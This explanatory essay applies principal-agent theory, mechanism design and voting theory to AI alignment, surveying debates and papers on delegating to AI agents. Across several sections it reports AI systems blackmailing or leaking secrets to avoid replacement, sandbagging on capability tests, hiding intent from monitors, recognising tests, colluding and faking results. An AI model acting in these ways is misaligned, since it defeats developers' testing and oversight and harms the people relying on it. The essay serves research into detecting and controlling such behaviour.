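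The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction about agency failure and thought the evidence was against it. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) lists what economists have found to make delegation harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who can coordinate. The list does not include intelligence, and most models already assume perfectly rational agents, with losses that are typically modest.

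Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in line with what agents produce. A principal who loses 20 of a possible 100 to agency problems would lose 40 of a possible 200 with agents twice as productive, and so keep 160 instead of 80. For Christiano's scenario to make people worse off, losses would have to grow much faster than output. Hanson also imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones, and Hanson thinks that anyone who considers AI radically different has to make the case for that.

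Christiano replied that these models make the principal as clever as the agent. If the principal were less clever, economists would usually represent the gap as hidden information, which is on Hanson's list. Christiano added that the child is worse off if the neighbouring kingdom gets cleverer advisers, because keeping up means leaving more and more decisions to the child's own advisers. Hanson answered that only certain information causes trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that there is no obvious reason for smarter agents to have more of it. He said some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and they don't show huge extra rents.

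Another reason the modest losses are not very reassuring is that the standard model assumes the principal understands the situation and is free not to hire anyone. Such a principal never accepts an arrangement that is worse, on average, than doing without the agent. The model therefore rules out disastrous decisions to delegate, so their absence from its results is not evidence that they don't happen outside it.

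*Governing AI Agents* cites a more direct test, experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents often earned more of a flawed reward than less capable ones but did worse on the true objective. This supports Christiano, but only when the reward stays the same as the agents improve. A principal who noticed the problem could change the reward, just as Hanson's young ruler could dismiss an adviser.

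### Actions the principal hasn't thought of

In 2020 Carlier and Davidson, who had consulted several economists, replied to Hanson at length. They concluded that the existing models provide little evidence about AI risk in either direction. Their most important objection is that in nearly all of these models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. The AI accidents people fear most involve actions the designer didn't foresee. In an example they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

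A small example shows why the assumption matters. An agent can work, at a cost of 10, and produce 100 for the principal, or it can do nothing. The principal offers 20 if the result passes a test, and expects to keep 80. But the agent can also fake the result, which the principal doesn't know. Faking costs the agent 1 and does 1,000 of damage to the principal. The agent nets 19 by faking and 10 by working, so it fakes, and the principal loses 1,020 including the payment. This loss cannot appear in a model where the agent's only options are to work or do nothing.

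Economists could add the third action, and Carlier and Davidson found a small literature that does something similar. But Carlier and Davidson thought such models teach little, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Here, the loss is 1,020 because the modeller chose the figure of 1,000. People who disagree about AI risk differ on whether such actions exist and whether designers will overlook them, and a modeller has to assume the answers.

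Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that real employers overlook things all the time, so economists would have had good reason to model this if leaving it out had made agency theory fail. He added that supply and demand is also a useful model, although its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, and complained that critics can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions.

Hanson has a point about simple models. Suppose the principal in the example suspects, with probability *q*, that the agent has some way to fake the result. Delegating is worthwhile on average if

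80 × (1 − *q*) > 1,020 × *q*

which means that *q* must be below about 7%. Now suppose that 900 of the damage would fall on other people. The principal's own loss is then only 120, including the payment, and delegating looks worthwhile for any *q* below 40%. A principal may therefore take a gamble that is terrible for everyone else, and Carlier and Davidson themselves expected that strong enough competition would lead principals to do so. Economics helps to predict who will take the risk, but the value of *q* has to come from studying the AI system. (Bergemann and colleagues have since developed a theory for designers who don't know an AI system's abilities.)

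Carlier and Davidson had two other objections to the models. Despite a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so Hanson has little evidence on that point. The models' conclusions are also very sensitive to details. The best contract can take almost any shape, depending on how effort affects outcomes. So there is no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be, and anyone interested in a particular system has to model it.

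### What an agency rent doesn't measure

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the gradual scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. In the earlier example, the worker earned an average of $40 for effort that cost $20, which left a rent of $20. If AI agents earned the same rent on each of a million projects, and could keep it, they would have $20 million. Each principal might be content with the bargain, but a model of the bargain doesn't cover what the agents do with the money. Carlier and Davidson say that if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, the harm doesn't count as an agency rent. Much of Christiano's concern is about who ends up with influence over the future, and people could lose most of that influence while getting richer.

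Whether AI agents would earn rents is also uncertain. The worker earned a rent because the manager couldn't impose a fine for failure. If the worker had paid $20 up front to get the job, the bonus would have motivated just as much effort and the rent would have been zero. Competition can also lower rents, and AI agents are easy to copy. But rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably earn some rents, but softened the claim after a reader pointed out that in some standard models they earn none.

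The concept of a rent hardly applies during training, because a model can't save its reward. A rent requires something lasting that the agent can use, such as money, computing time or access to accounts. If the operator switches an agent off after each task, the agent can't accumulate these unless it can store them somewhere. So for a deployed system, it makes sense to look for balances, saved passwords and permissions that outlast the task.

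### Who enforces the contract

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong made a different objection to Hanson's argument. Economists usually assume that a court will enforce the contract, but human institutions may be too weak to detect and punish misconduct by very powerful AI. Armstrong also pointed out that the economic literature covers only some agency problems, and that in politics agents often betray their principals, sometimes with disastrous results. Carlier and Davidson likewise thought that kings killed by their own guards might be a closer parallel to many AI scenarios than employees who shirk.

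They still expected contracts to remain enforceable while AI systems are about as capable as people. They added that people would stop using AI agents they couldn't enforce agreements with. This seems too optimistic, because people might discover the problem late, or keep using the agents because their competitors do.

A reader of their essay objected that Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally, because people build software to do what they want rather than signing agreements with it. The "contract" is then whatever motives training produces, and no court has to enforce those. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already called this a seemingly critical difference, since human workers arrive with their own interests, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that although most people dislike work, designers might be able to build agents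 that have no wish to shirk.

Principal-agent theory is useful to AI developers mainly because training does not yet reliably give a system the intended motives. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers trained to write code with security flaws. When a user mentioned trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin, which the original model had not done. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents optimise something, but that nobody can be sure what.

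The reader was therefore right that courts matter less for AI than for employees, but this doesn't make Hanson's conclusion right, because hidden motives replace enforcement as the problem. A developer has powers over a model that no employer has over a worker, such as retraining it and testing it thousands of times. But an employer can assume that a worker wants more money, and a developer can't safely make a similar assumption about a model.

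The person who trains a model is also often not the person who uses it. Phelps and Ranson posted a summary under Hanson's essay of a 2023 experiment in which shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training than GPT-3.5 did. Both models are old, and one shopping task is weak evidence about catastrophe. Still, the result supports using agency theory, because a user's agent may act on priorities that somebody else gave it.

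### The 2026 case for the analogy

The strongest recent defence of the analogy is *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, which concerns systems where a supervising agent delegates parts of a task to other agents. It argues that these systems meet the conditions for an agency problem, partly because the supervisor lacks information. The supervisor doesn't see everything the other agents read, can't interpret their weights and may not see their reasoning. It could ask for all of this, but processing it would defeat the purpose of delegating.

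The paper's evidence for the other ingredient, conflicting goals, comes from experiments in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. The results fit Hanson's view, since hidden information and conflicting goals are the usual subject of agency theory. But the models also did something like what Christiano had predicted, which was that systems would protect their own influence, although the researchers had constructed the situations.

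The paper then applies two standard terms to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its principal doesn't share. Moral hazard means hidden action, and it covers a model that is already misbehaving unseen. Adverse selection means hidden information about what kind of agent one is hiring, and it covers a model that behaves well until people trust it with more power. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better monitoring can catch present misconduct, but detecting a model that is behaving well until it gains power requires tests that can tell a well-motivated model from one that is pretending.

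The paper admits that "contract" is poorly defined for AI, and suggests that releasing a model to the public is the nearest equivalent to signing one. It also argues that economic theory may suit language models better than people, since developers train them to optimise an objective. This doesn't follow, because a trained model doesn't necessarily pursue reward. The paper also doesn't show that any of its proposals, such as reputation systems or tournaments, made an alignment problem easier.

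*An Economy of AI Agents*, the chapter by Hadfield and Koh, is more cautious and supports Carlier and Davidson on this question. It warns against simply relabelling the humans in economic models as AI agents, because small differences in behaviour can have large effects once many agents interact. It also notes that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that courts and credit agencies rely on. This supports Armstrong's concern about enforcement, even for agents that are not especially powerful.

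*Governing AI Agents* accepts that information, authority and loyalty pose similar problems for human and AI agents, but doubts that the usual incentives will solve them. An AI agent may not care about money. A developer could try to make it care, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage. Many failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus does not fix. A customer service agent that invents a refund policy may simply not know the real one. It is worth checking whether the missing information and a clear instruction fix the failure before designing an incentive.

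## Rebuilding incentive theory for AI with unknown goals and abilities

An AI agent with the right information and a clear instruction can still fail, because it may be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. In September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published a version of mechanism design for a designer who knows neither an AI's goals nor its abilities. It is probably the fullest attempt so far to rebuild the theory for AI, though it contains only theorems and deliberately simple examples, with no experiments.

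### Abilities that an AI can hide but not fake

In this framework every AI agent has a type, which the agent knows and the designer doesn't. A type has four parts:

- the actions the agent can carry out
- its preferences about actions in each possible state of the world
- its beliefs about which state is likely
- the information it will be able to get before it acts

The designer commits to a set of rules, and the agent then reports a type. The mechanism returns a plan that specifies an action for each thing the agent might learn. The agent then learns something privately and acts. It gets whatever the action is worth to it, plus a reward that can depend on its report, its action and the state. A reward of minus infinity represents an action the designer has blocked.

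Here, a "report" is anything the designer bases later treatment on, such as a test score, an answer in an interview, a request for approval or good behaviour during a trial period. An AI might misreport deliberately, for example by scoring low because it has worked out that a high score will bring restrictions. Training can have a similar effect without any planning by the AI, by removing only the misconduct that testers catch.

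This theory's distinctive premise is that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. A model that can write a working cyberattack can pretend that it can't, but a weaker model can't produce the attack. Formally, one type can pose as another only if it can do everything the other can and has information at least as good. The premise covers only ability, so a misaligned model can still claim to be aligned. Even for ability, the premise is an approximation, because a model that has memorised the answers to a test or found a flaw in the grader will look more capable than it is.

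Bergemann and colleagues use this premise to prove their revelation principle. If any mechanism can achieve an outcome, the designer can also achieve it by asking the AI for its type and recommending a plan, with rewards that make honesty and obedience the AI's best choice. The proof resembles the one with the clerk, but the clerk now returns a plan and accepts only reports that the AI could back up. An AI that can pose as a weaker type could also have sent any message the weaker type could send in the original mechanism, so lying to the clerk gives it no new options. The rules must also deter double deviations, such as pretending to be weak to get looser supervision and then using the hidden ability.

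### Which behaviour rewards can produce

The next result gives a test for whether any rewards could produce the behaviour a designer wants. Suppose the designer wants a purchasing agent to buy brand X for hospitals and brand Y for schools. The agent knows which customer it is serving, but the designer sees only the brand, so the reward can depend only on the brand. Rewards aside, the agent would gain 5 by buying Y for a hospital, so the reward for X must exceed the reward for Y by at least 5. The agent would lose 3 by buying X for a school, so the extra reward for X can't be more than 3. No reward satisfies both conditions. If the agent would lose 7 at schools instead, any extra reward between 5 and 7 would work.

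We can see this more quickly by adding up what the agent would gain by swapping the two actions. The total is 5 − 3 = 2 in the impossible case and 5 − 7 = −2 in the possible one. Rewards don't affect the total, because they cancel when the agent takes each action in place of the other. The same holds for longer loops, in which the agent takes the second action in place of the first, the third in place of the second, and so on back to the start. Some set of rewards will work exactly when no loop has gains that add up to more than zero, a condition economists call cyclical monotonicity.

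That check covers obedience after a given report, and honesty requires a similar check across reports. Each report leads to a package of permissions and rewards, and each type values a package at what it could get by using it selfishly, even by disobeying the plan. In any loop of types where each can pose as the next, the gains each type would get from taking the next type's package must not add up to more than zero. Bergemann and colleagues call the combined condition nested cyclical monotonicity, because the obedience check is part of the honesty check.

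Honesty is easier to achieve when pretence works in only one direction. An abler AI can pose as a weaker one but not the reverse, so there is no loop in which each poses as the other. A designer who can offer any reward can therefore always make honesty worthwhile for the abler AI. This matters for the next example, where the designer can't offer rewards.

### Sandbagging with two types

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. To see when an AI benefits from it, suppose a company sets a spending limit for an AI purchasing agent. The right amount to spend on each purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the agent can tell what it is. The agent wants to overspend by a fixed amount, called its bias. The company's loss is the square of the error, so a $10 error produces a loss of 100 and a $20 error produces a loss of 400.

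The agent is equally likely to be one of two types. The weaker type can handle purchases of up to $80 and the more capable type up to $100. One type has a bias of $10 and the other $40, and the company knows which has which. If the company also knew its agent's type, the formula in Bergemann and colleagues would set the limit at $100 minus the bias or the most the agent can handle, whichever is lower.

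| | Abler type has the $10 bias | Abler type has the $40 bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal limit for the weaker type | $60 | $80 |
| Ideal limit for the abler type | $90 | $60 |
| Average loss with ideal limits | 417 | 423 |
| Average loss with the best single limit ($71) | 468 | 468 |

If the abler type is less biased, the company can set a test purchase of $100 and give a $90 limit to agents that pass and a $60 limit to those that fail. Both types prefer the $90 limit, so the abler agent passes the test, but the weaker agent can't. The company's average loss is 417, the same as if it had known the type from the start.

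If the more able type is also more biased, the ideal limits would penalise passing the test. The more able agent would fail on purpose to get the $80 limit, and the average loss would be 490. The company would do better to ignore the test and give every agent a limit of $71. No pair of separate limits would improve on this, because a more able agent will hide its ability whenever doing so earns it a higher limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove the same result for a whole range of types. Asking agents about their ability works perfectly when bias falls with ability, but is useless when bias rises with it. In intermediate cases, such as when moderately able systems are the most biased, some types have to share a limit while the most able can earn a higher one.

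Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that tie the release of a model to its measured abilities, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Such policies could encourage sandbagging if models come to treat the requirements as something to avoid.

However, the company has to know whether more capable systems are more or less biased, which is a major point of disagreement. If it wrongly expected the more capable type to be less biased and offered limits of $60 and $90, its average loss would be 642, well above the 468 it could achieve without testing.

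The result also depends on the company having only permissions to offer. By the loop test, a bonus for passing would solve the problem, because the weaker agent can't claim it. On the squared scale, the more capable agent values an $80 limit 987 more than a $60 limit, so a bonus worth at least 987 would make it honest. But this works only if the AI cares about the bonus, and the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't do better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

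### Lower bias or less uncertainty

The second application compares training methods. Every type can now spend any amount and claim any bias, so asking is useless again. Under mild conditions the best rule is a single limit,

limit = 100 − √(average bias² + variance of bias)

If training always produces a bias of $30, the limit is $70 and the loss is 540. If it produces a bias of $10 or $50 with equal probability, the limit is $64 and the loss is 568. Without a limit, the losses would be 900 and 1,300, so uncertainty about the bias adds 400 to the loss without a limit but only 28 with one. Bergemann and colleagues also show that reducing the average bias makes reducing the uncertainty more valuable, and vice versa. A less biased model gets a looser limit, which gives the company more reason to learn how the model will use that freedom.

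They call low variance "interpretability", and by that definition more interpretability can increase the company's loss. A bias that is always $40 gives an average loss of 747, while a bias equally likely to be $30 or $50 gives only 726, because the limit restrains the model with the $50 bias while the one with the $30 bias does more good. This comparison is between two training methods that produce different models, so it doesn't show that understanding a particular model is harmful. If a tool revealed whether a model's bias was $30 or $50, the company could set the limit at $70 or $50 accordingly, and its average loss would fall to 687.

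### Using two agents to check each other

Suppose two AI agents inspect a shipment, which is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one agent finds the fault, and it is equally likely to be either of them. Both agents like approving shipments, but the company wants only sound ones approved and can't check for itself.

An agent that finds a fault knows that the other found nothing. An agent that finds nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. Each report therefore implies a forecast of the other agent's report, and the company can score the forecast.

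| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing expects a reward of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for a false alarm. An agent that found a fault expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases, even though nobody checks the shipment. The company also adds a reward that cancels each agent's preference for approval, and allows only the action that the two reports call for.

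Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can use this method to get any behaviour the agents are capable of. The theorem needs rewards that are free and as large as necessary, and agents whose beliefs about the others differ from type to type. The designer must also know what each type would believe and want, even without knowing which type it faces. That is a lot to know about a language model. (Researchers have tried peer scoring on real models without giving the designer this knowledge.)

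As with the ordinary revelation principle, there may also be worse equilibria. In one equilibrium of the shipment example, the first agent always reports a fault and the second never does. The first then scores 1 instead of 7/9, and the second scores 1/9 instead of −1, so neither gains by changing. As a result, the company rejects every shipment, including the sound ones. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to later work.

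*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) shows that this kind of scoring can't stop small lies when types vary continuously, as an ability might. The penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, but the gain may grow only in proportion to its size. If a lie of size *h* gains the agent *h* and brings a penalty of 100*h*², the agent benefits from any lie smaller than 0.01. Making the penalty ten times larger only reduces that threshold to 0.001.

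The designer can also make each agent's reward depend on what the other agent does. Suppose one purchasing agent wants to overspend by $10 and another to underspend by $10. Both know the right amount, and the company cares about both purchases. If the company penalises each agent by 4.5 times the square of the gap between their purchases, each ends up $1 from the right amount. A larger penalty brings them closer to it.

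This works because the company knows that the biases are equal and opposite. Bergemann and colleagues extend it to any known relationship in which one agent's bias falls as the other's rises. Their reward is more complicated and uses the gap between the two actions to work out both biases. If both agents wanted to overspend by $10, they would agree, incur no penalty and go on overspending. Two copies of one model would probably share a bias in this way. With biases of $20 over and $10 under, the penalty in the example would pull both purchases towards overspending by $5.

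### A weak monitor for a stronger system

In the last application, a weak but better understood AI monitors a stronger one. Suppose the purchasing agent's bias is either zero or $30. The monitor doesn't know the right amount to spend but can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor is also biased and prefers every purchase to be $10 too high.

The company can let the monitor approve or reject the agent, with a fixed purchase of $50 if it rejects. It can let the monitor set an upper or lower limit on purchases. Or it can let the monitor choose the agent's reward for each amount. The company's losses are then:

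| What the monitor controls | Agent has no bias | Agent has a $30 bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 900 |
| Limits | 27 | 633 |
| Rewards | 100 | 100 |

A monitor that controls rewards can make the agent overspend by $10, whatever the agent's own bias. This is a big improvement if the agent is badly biased, but it makes an unbiased agent worse. In this example, the company should give the monitor only the power to approve if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, use limits if it is between about 9% and 12%, and give the monitor control of rewards if it is above about 12%.

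Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schedules that also removes the effect of the monitor's bias. The monitor picks a schedule by stating the agent's bias, and the schedule cancels exactly that amount. Each schedule also allows an absurd purchase of, say, $160, with a reward that attracts the agent only if the monitor has understated the bias. A second absurd option deters overstatement. If the agent's bias is $30, the monitor would like to say $20, so that the agent keeps overspending by $10. The agent does so when the right amount is below $90, but above $90 it makes the $160 purchase. On the squared scale, the monitor would gain 90 and lose 293 by understating the bias, so it tells the truth and every purchase is exactly right. The company needs to know only an upper bound on the monitor's bias.

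The design is ingenious, but an honest mistake by the monitor can do harm. If the monitor estimates the bias at $28 instead of $30, the agent makes the absurd purchase 2% of the time. That might be tolerable for office supplies, but no sensible designer would leave a dangerous action available to keep a monitor honest. The monitor may also fail to detect the bias at all. Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught the model to hide its intent.

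### Whether the premises hold

All of this treats AI systems as having preferences. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that these might be whatever training has reinforced, or a shorthand for consistent choices. They also expect market competition to push AI systems towards consistency. The evidence that current models choose consistently is mixed. The theory also requires a model to have the same preferences in use as it had in the test, and to weigh them against the rewards on offer.

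The results that rely on permissions depend less on knowing the AI's goals. A $71 limit holds whatever the agent wants, although predicting which agents will sandbag still requires some idea of their preferences. Peer scores, coupled rewards and the monitor's reward schedules work only if the AI responds to rewards as predicted. They are best suited to training, where rewards take no resources to give and do change behaviour. But the framework assumes that rewards are added to fixed preferences, and training with a reward may change the preferences themselves.

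The designer must also follow the announced rules. When the more capable type is less biased, this is easy, because each limit is the one the company would choose anyway after seeing the test result. When the more capable type is more biased, a company that promised everyone $71 would want to cut the limit to $60 for any agent that revealed its ability. A real developer that discovers a dangerous ability may retrain or withdraw the model, even if it promised not to. A model that expects this has a reason to sandbag, even when the rules would otherwise make honesty its best choice.

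The framework is also static. An "action" can in principle be a plan covering months of work, but Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may revise the rules after seeing what an agent does. Tian extends the theory to repeated dealings but still assumes that the designer commits in advance. In one example from the extended model, the AI values deployment, and a higher test score makes deployment less likely. If the AI holds back 20 points when the developer always uses the score, it holds back 10 when the developer uses it half the time and none when the developer never uses it, so the scores are most accurate when the developer ignores them. Every type of AI in this simple model normally holds back by the same amount, so a developer who knew that amount could add it back, but in practice the developer would have to guess it.

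Tian also finds a reason to give an AI more autonomy in stages. At the start, the AI knows things about itself that the designer doesn't, which justifies tighter control. This reason weakens as the AI changes and its original type becomes a poorer guide to its current one. Control doesn't have to loosen steadily, because the AI's type can change for the worse, and hidden actions are a separate reason for restrictions.

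On her blog, Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling objects that the framework has a designer with fixed beliefs and no account of who may change the rules when circumstances change. She recommends systems that correct themselves, such as an electricity market in which household devices bid for power and the price adjusts every few minutes. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, the market kept demand within the limits of the local line and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%. The objection is fair, but the example is an easy case because a meter shows at once when a power line is overloaded, and nobody has a comparable way to detect misalignment.

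### Controlling what the AI sees or remembers

Other economists have looked for methods that don't depend on rewards. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer chooses what information to give an AI that is either fully aligned or wants to do as much harm as possible. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't. The designer gives the AI one attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and an aligned AI says so, for an average gain of 0.4 per patient. But a misaligned AI could say that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This also adds up to 40% of all patients, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the whole larger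 group, none of whom need it, for an average loss of 0.6.

The designer can reduce the risk by giving the AI an attribute that singles out fewer patients. With one covering just under 20%, the AI can do about 0.2 of good or 0.2 of harm. It can't get the designer to treat the remaining patients, who make up just over 80%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and only 40% of all patients are known to need it. To maximize the average payoff, the designer should give the AI the full attribute if the chance of misalignment is below one-third, and no information if it is above one-half. In between, the 20% attribute, which Fudenberg and Liang call the hedge point, is best. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the designer should switch directly from full information to none at one-half.

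This approach doesn't require the AI to respond to incentives, because it limits the worst that the AI can do. However, it also limits what an aligned AI can do. The approach covers a single decision and requires reliable data on how many patients need treatment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) likewise supports partial delegation. It proves that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment when people and the AI value outcomes differently. It also proves that delegating particular kinds can be worthwhile with moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than people.

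Another approach is to control what the AI remembers. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a developer who can't punish an AI or restrict its actions, but can test it before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned AI that recognised the tests would pass them all and then misbehave. The developer therefore makes the tests look like real work and erases the AI's memory after each one. Running identical copies of the AI has the same effect. An employer can't use either method on human employees.

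Suppose a misaligned AI gains 9 by behaving badly once deployed, loses 1 by behaving well, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. The developer runs *N* tests and deploys the AI only if it passes them all. The AI can't tell one task from another, so it has to behave well with the same probability *p* in each. Its expected payoff is

*p*<sup>*N*</sup> × (9 − 10*p*)

which is highest when *p* = 0.9 × *N*/(*N* + 1). With ten tests, the AI behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, it behaves well 88% of the time but has only a 0.2% chance. An aligned AI always passes.

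The developer could also demand good behaviour in slightly less than 90% of a large number of tests. Misaligned AIs would then pass, but they would also behave well almost 90% of the time in use, which might be good enough. Here the developer does need to commit to acting on the test results. If misaligned AIs were worth deploying anyway, it would be tempted to deploy them whatever the results, and they would then have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the developer can still screen out misaligned AIs, but only if they forget earlier tests. If they remember them, they can save their bad behaviour for a point where they would be deployed, which makes testing no better than relying on the developer's initial judgment.

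Frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, according to research that Bergemann and colleagues cite. But Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the AI might notice in real work also appears in tests at some minimum rate. The number of tests needed could be very large. If a clue is present in most real tasks but in only one test in 100,000, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of including it. The tasks must also be easy to simulate and grade, and harmless during testing. These conditions hold for proving a theorem, but probably not for running a business for a year.

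## Using votes, peer scoring, debate and audits in training

Rewards change a model's behaviour most dependably during training. Researchers have built human coordination mechanisms into training by using votes, comparisons with peers, debates or audits to produce the reward.

| | Who takes part | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | People who compare answers | Scores fitted to their choices |
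| Peer scoring | Several models answering the same question | How much one answer helps to predict another |
| Debate | A model that answers and a model that criticises | A judge model's verdict |
| Audit | A model that answers or declines, and a model that looks for errors | Payments that depend on what both of them did |

The voters are still people, so voting theory applies without any assumptions about AI. In peer scoring, debate and audits, models replace the human participants.

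### How mixed preferences become a Borda count

To train a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, developers fit a score *r* for each answer so that the chance of a person preferring *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))</sup>)

The Bradley–Terry model uses the scores of two answers to predict what share of people will prefer each one. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The model treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion, but annotators often disagree because they want different things.

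Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. A's average is 1.2, B's is 1.4 and C's is 0.4, so B wins.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. In this example the best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. They imply that most people prefer B to A, which is false:

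| | Share of annotators | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The table shows why, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general case. The fitted scores can't match every row, but the best fit matches each answer's total. A's real wins add up to 120% (60 + 60), and so do its predicted wins (42 + 78). If the totals differed, moving A's score up or down would improve the fit. These totals are the Borda scores, and an answer has a higher predicted total only if its fitted score is higher, so the two rankings agree.

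Training on the scores can magnify a small lead. In the standard theory, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e<sup>*βr*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how strongly training favors high scores. If the model starts equally likely to give each of the three answers, it gives B 51% of the time when *β* is 1 and about 95% when *β* is 10.

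B isn't obviously the wrong choice, because 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and the usual complaint is that this rewards blandness. A developer should be more worried about having adopted a voting rule without deliberately choosing it.

Developers can also change the voting rule by accident. Many collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins.

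Near-duplicates can change the result too. If the split between the two groups were 70 to 30, A would win the Borda count by 1.4 to 1.3. If a paraphrase of C were added and everybody ranked it just below C, first place would be worth 3 points and B would win by 2.3 to 2.1, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample.

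These results assume unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, whereas a real reward model is a neural network that has to generalise from a small sample. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, a proof that training on human feedback does respect majorities when a single person labels each comparison. This offers limited reassurance, because one label may not reflect the population. In the example, there is a 40% chance that whoever compares A with B will prefer B.

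### What the votes leave out

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

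Suppose 80% of users lose 1 from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it is worth 9.2 per user on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. The comparisons would look the same if the 20% gained only 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on comparisons can always recover the average benefit, however much data it has. A developer who wants to protect strongly affected minorities therefore has to ask people something else, such as how much an answer matters to them. (That has its own problem, since people can exaggerate.)

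Mixed data leaves traces that developers can use to look for this kind of failure. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, using a public dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. When the models were trained on one kind of label, the content of the answers explained 77% or 89% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they were trained on both, it explained 53%, a sign that something outside the data was affecting the labels.

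An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range of scores cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This works because helpful but harmful answers have an especially wide range.

### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

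Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Halpern and colleagues argue that developers can use it to identify which rule their training method applies, learn when that rule fails, and find alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues for building the chosen rule into the quantity that training minimises, where other people can inspect it.

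Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. In the example, it would always give A. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this method matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1984. The difference from scoring matters most when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, but a lottery over the three answers can. Such cycles may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that, for general preferences, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows.

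*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't represent society's preferences, whichever voting rule combines the labels. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model with good properties doesn't guarantee that the model trained with it will have them too. The theorems about voting rules therefore cover only one step in producing the model, though they carry over easily because the voters are human.

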